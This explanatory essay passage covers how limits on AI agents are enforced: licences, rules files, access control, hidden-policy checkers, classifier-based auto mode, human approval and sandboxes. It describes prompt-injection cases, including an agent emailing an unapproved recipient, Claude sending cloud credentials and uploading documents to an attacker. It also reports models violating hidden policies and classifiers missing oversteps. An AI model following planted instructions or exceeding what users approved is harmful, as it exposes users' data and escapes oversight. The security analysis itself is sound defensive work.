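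An open-weight licence has no such mechanism. Meta's licences for its Llama models include an acceptable use policy that forbids some uses, including military ones. Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaches it. The user must then delete the model, but Meta can't check whether they have. By contrast, OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that contains no list of forbidden uses.

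The main weakness of a licence is that breaches are hard to detect. A developer may learn of one if a company advertises a product built on the model or a researcher publishes a paper about it, but has no such evidence when someone uses the model to write fraudulent emails on a private computer. It is also unsettled whether copyright, which licences usually rest on, protects a model's weights, since a computer produces them during training. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it, which may not include someone who got a copy from a friend.

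A licence can still influence a large company, which has assets to lose, lawyers who read the terms and employees who might report a breach. An anonymous user has much less to fear from it. The most dangerous uses also already carry criminal penalties far worse than the loss of a licence.

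## What can enforcement not cover, and what does it cost?

A technical check works without a court or a cooperative customer, but someone has to state the limit in terms a program can test. Many limits on agents are hard to state that way because they depend on what a file means, what the user intended, or what has happened since the user gave permission.

### Written rules with no matching control

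Developers often write security rules for Claude Code in a project's CLAUDE.md file. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public files to find how many of these rules the product's permission settings or sandbox could enforce without extra code. A program found candidate sentences by searching for words such as "never" and "must", a language model classified them, and two security practitioners checked a sample of 180. The built-in controls could fully enforce only 4.4% of the security rules, including their conditions. Looser standards raised the figure to as much as 16.6%.

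The near misses were of four kinds:

- Some rules have a condition. A developer may want the agent to publish a software package only as part of a release, but a deny rule on the publishing command would block releases too.
- Some concern content. "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, while permission patterns match only commands, paths and web domains.
- Some depend on meaning or on the state of a system, such as a rule that one component may read a stored value but never change it.
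- Some concern where data flows. A network allowlist can name a destination but can't limit the traffic to one purpose.

Some of the other 95.6% could be enforced. Yan excluded hooks and other custom code, and a scanner could catch many committed passwords. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and most of the projects were new and little known. Still, a developer who writes such a rule isn't told whether any control enforces it.

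### An email that every permission allows

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives three reasons why permissions are hard to fit to agents. Its main example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it, and sends a summary to Alice, a contact at a partner organisation.

First, the user grants authority before the plan is complete. The assistant could analyse the records locally or send them to an outside analysis service. Both plans may produce a good report, but the second discloses the records to another company. An operator who grants exactly the permissions the second plan needs seems to follow least privilege, but allows more than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first look for an adequate plan whose permissions, *A*, fall within those already granted, *G* (*A* ⊆ *G*), and ask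 for more only if it finds none.

Second, information can guide a decision without authorising it. An agent permitted to email Alice can look up her address in a trusted directory, but following a retrieved document's request to copy in Bob would add a new recipient. Restricting the form of an answer, as FIDES does when it accepts only yes or no, doesn't ensure that the source has the authority to give it. If an agent asks whether a draft is approved for external release, a "yes" from a source with no right to approve it could still lead to the release of confidential data.

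Suppose the agent follows the document and emails Bob:

1. The policy that the user approved allows one summary to go to one person, Alice.
2. The system that issues the credential reduces this to a general permission to send mail.
3. The agent calls the mail service with Bob's address.
4. The service confirms that the credential is genuine and covers sending mail, so it delivers the summary.

The credential check worked correctly, but the user would have forbidden the email. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang require the set of actions that the credentials and checks allow, *E*, to be a subset of those the approved policy allows, *P* (*E* ⊆ *P*). Here, *E* includes mail to Bob, but *P* does not. A call policy that checks the recipient and the content would fix this mismatch.

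Third, approvals can become outdated, and this is harder to fix. If the user withdraws approval while a message to Alice is waiting in a queue, the message still passes the checks on content, recipient and credential. To stop it, the system has to record which approval each action relies on and confirm just before sending that the approval still holds. If the user has changed their mind but told nobody, no check can detect it.

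Revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a message that a service has already accepted. If the request times out, the agent may not know whether the message was sent. If it tries again, the service can recognise an exact repeat, but an agent that replans may reword the request or switch tools, so the repeat looks new.

### Facts that neither the user nor the agent can see

Sometimes the user asks for the forbidden action in good faith. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that human resources has restricted to itself and managers. The file listing shows neither the pay guidance nor the restriction.

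Wu and Gong built 60 such cases and 60 harmless ones, and ran five models on them. The models violated the hidden policy in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%). Nobody had given them the policy, and the system prompt discouraged unnecessary questions, so this wasn't disobedience. When the researchers added the general rules to the prompt, without saying which files or people they covered, violations fell to 122 (40.7%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 still violated the policy in 25% of cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. A simple filter that searched the visible text for sensitive words and figures caught only about 40% of violations.

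The researchers then built a checker, Sentinel, with access to the hidden facts. It keeps a map of people and documents with their restrictions, applies each proposed action to a copy of the map, and tests the result against seven rules. Sentinel classified 93% of runs correctly, with five false alarms, but missed 37 of 304 violations. Many of the misses were cases its rules didn't cover.

A limit that depends on hidden facts can therefore be enforced, but only if someone has recorded those facts. The benchmark gave Sentinel a complete and accurate map, which few organisations have. In the onboarding example, someone would have had to label the sheet before putting it in the folder.

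### A second model as judge

A language model can apply rules too vague for a pattern, such as "don't go beyond what the user asked for". Claude Code's auto mode uses one in place of a human approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Ordinary code lets through tools that can't change anything, as well as edits inside the project folder.
2. For most other calls, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions.
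3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the call, it reconsiders with written reasoning.
4. The harness returns each refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it turns to the user.

Anthropic measured errors on 10,000 of its employees' ordinary tool calls, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out:

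| Version | Ordinary calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

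The agent can't skip the check, but the classifier's answer is again probabilistic. This also applies to what Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls hard denies, which are categories of action the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. The classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of these categories.

In OpenAI's Codex, an agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only its requests to act outside. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't widen the sandbox. If the reviewer wrongly approves a request, a harmful action can still run outside.

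### How well does human approval work?

An approval prompt pauses a tool call and shows the proposed action to the user. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a Codex user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. As with Replit's publishing screen, the agent can't skip the prompt, but the protection depends on the person who answers it.

Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts and, in August 2026, 97%. These high rates don't prove that users are inattentive, because most proposed actions are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read some requests more closely, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

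Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

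The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. But the decline within sessions fits Anthropic's other data, and even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might therefore help without making people reliable reviewers.

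Users also remove permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed it to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Developers have responded by having their agents ask users for permission less often. An operating-system sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. OpenAI reports that with automatic review, Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in auto mode by default, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

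Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, *Inside the lethal trifecta*, similarly advises approving safe, frequent actions automatically and keeping human approval for rare, irreversible ones. He would tie each approval to a specific request with a passkey or a similar device, so that an agent can't fake or reuse it. This proves that someone approved the request, but not that they understood it.

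### Unfinished tasks and upkeep

The most visible drawback is that agents leave some work unfinished, as with CaMeL on AgentDojo. McKerchar reports that pilot projects have failed because their operators constrained the agents too tightly to be useful.

A wrong refusal does less harm if the agent can try another way. Auto mode wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless calls, so an agent that makes 500 of them is wrongly refused twice on average. If each refusal ended the session, long jobs would rarely finish, but usually the agent only has to retry. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though these users chose the mode and may already have differed from others.

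Someone also has to write the policies and keep them current. Every new service needs an entry on the network allowlist, and McKerchar warns that this becomes a considerable burden across many agents. His stricter design gives the agent only fixed tools, so it can't compose its own network requests, but it also can't use a service until somebody defines a tool for it. Zhou and Zhang add that a tool may start forwarding data to another company without any change to its name or parameters, so a policy can become wrong even if nobody edits it.

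Isolation has side effects too. Anthropic first ran its office agent, Claude Cowork, entirely inside a virtual machine. When the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user fix the problem, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't inspect the virtual machine, which made the agent harder to monitor.

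### Controls outside the model or judgement inside it?

Many security engineers hold that a prompt is never a security control. McKerchar, of Sophos, advises companies to assume that an attacker will take over the model and to rely on barriers outside it. He cites research in which human testers bypassed all 12 of the prompt-injection defences they attacked. Sophos sells security products, but Anthropic, which sells models, has similar evidence. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction didn't look suspicious because it came from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped Claude from following it.

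The opposing argument is that developers must train good judgement into the model, because the access an agent needs for its work is often enough to do harm. An agent allowed to delete old files can delete the wrong ones, and one allowed to write to Alice can send her a misleading report. McKerchar concedes that a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing credentials it legitimately holds. In Wu and Gong's results, the choice of model also mattered where checks lacked the facts, since Sonnet and GPT-5.4 nano had the same rules but very different violation rates. But even Sonnet violated the policy in a quarter of cases, so judgement didn't make up for the missing information.

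Some harm that an AI does within its permissions happens because those permissions are too broad. Claude Cowork's network allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service. A malicious file contained an attacker's key for that service, and Claude followed the file's instructions and uploaded the user's documents to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. The fix required no change in the model's judgement, but a check of this kind could not detect whether a report to Alice is misleading.

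The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest, because both leave some decisions to the model within limits it can't change. Anthropic advises developers to contain the agent first and then shape the model's behaviour, and it describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox. McKerchar accepts that agents need some freedom to be useful.

People can still disagree about how much access a well-behaved model should get. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. It argues that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but acknowledges that wider access makes the worst failure more damaging. If the chance of a failure fell to a tenth and the damage rose 100-fold, the expected damage would be ten times higher. A model's better judgement can justify wider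 access only if the chance of failure falls faster than the potential damage grows, or if an outside limit caps the damage.
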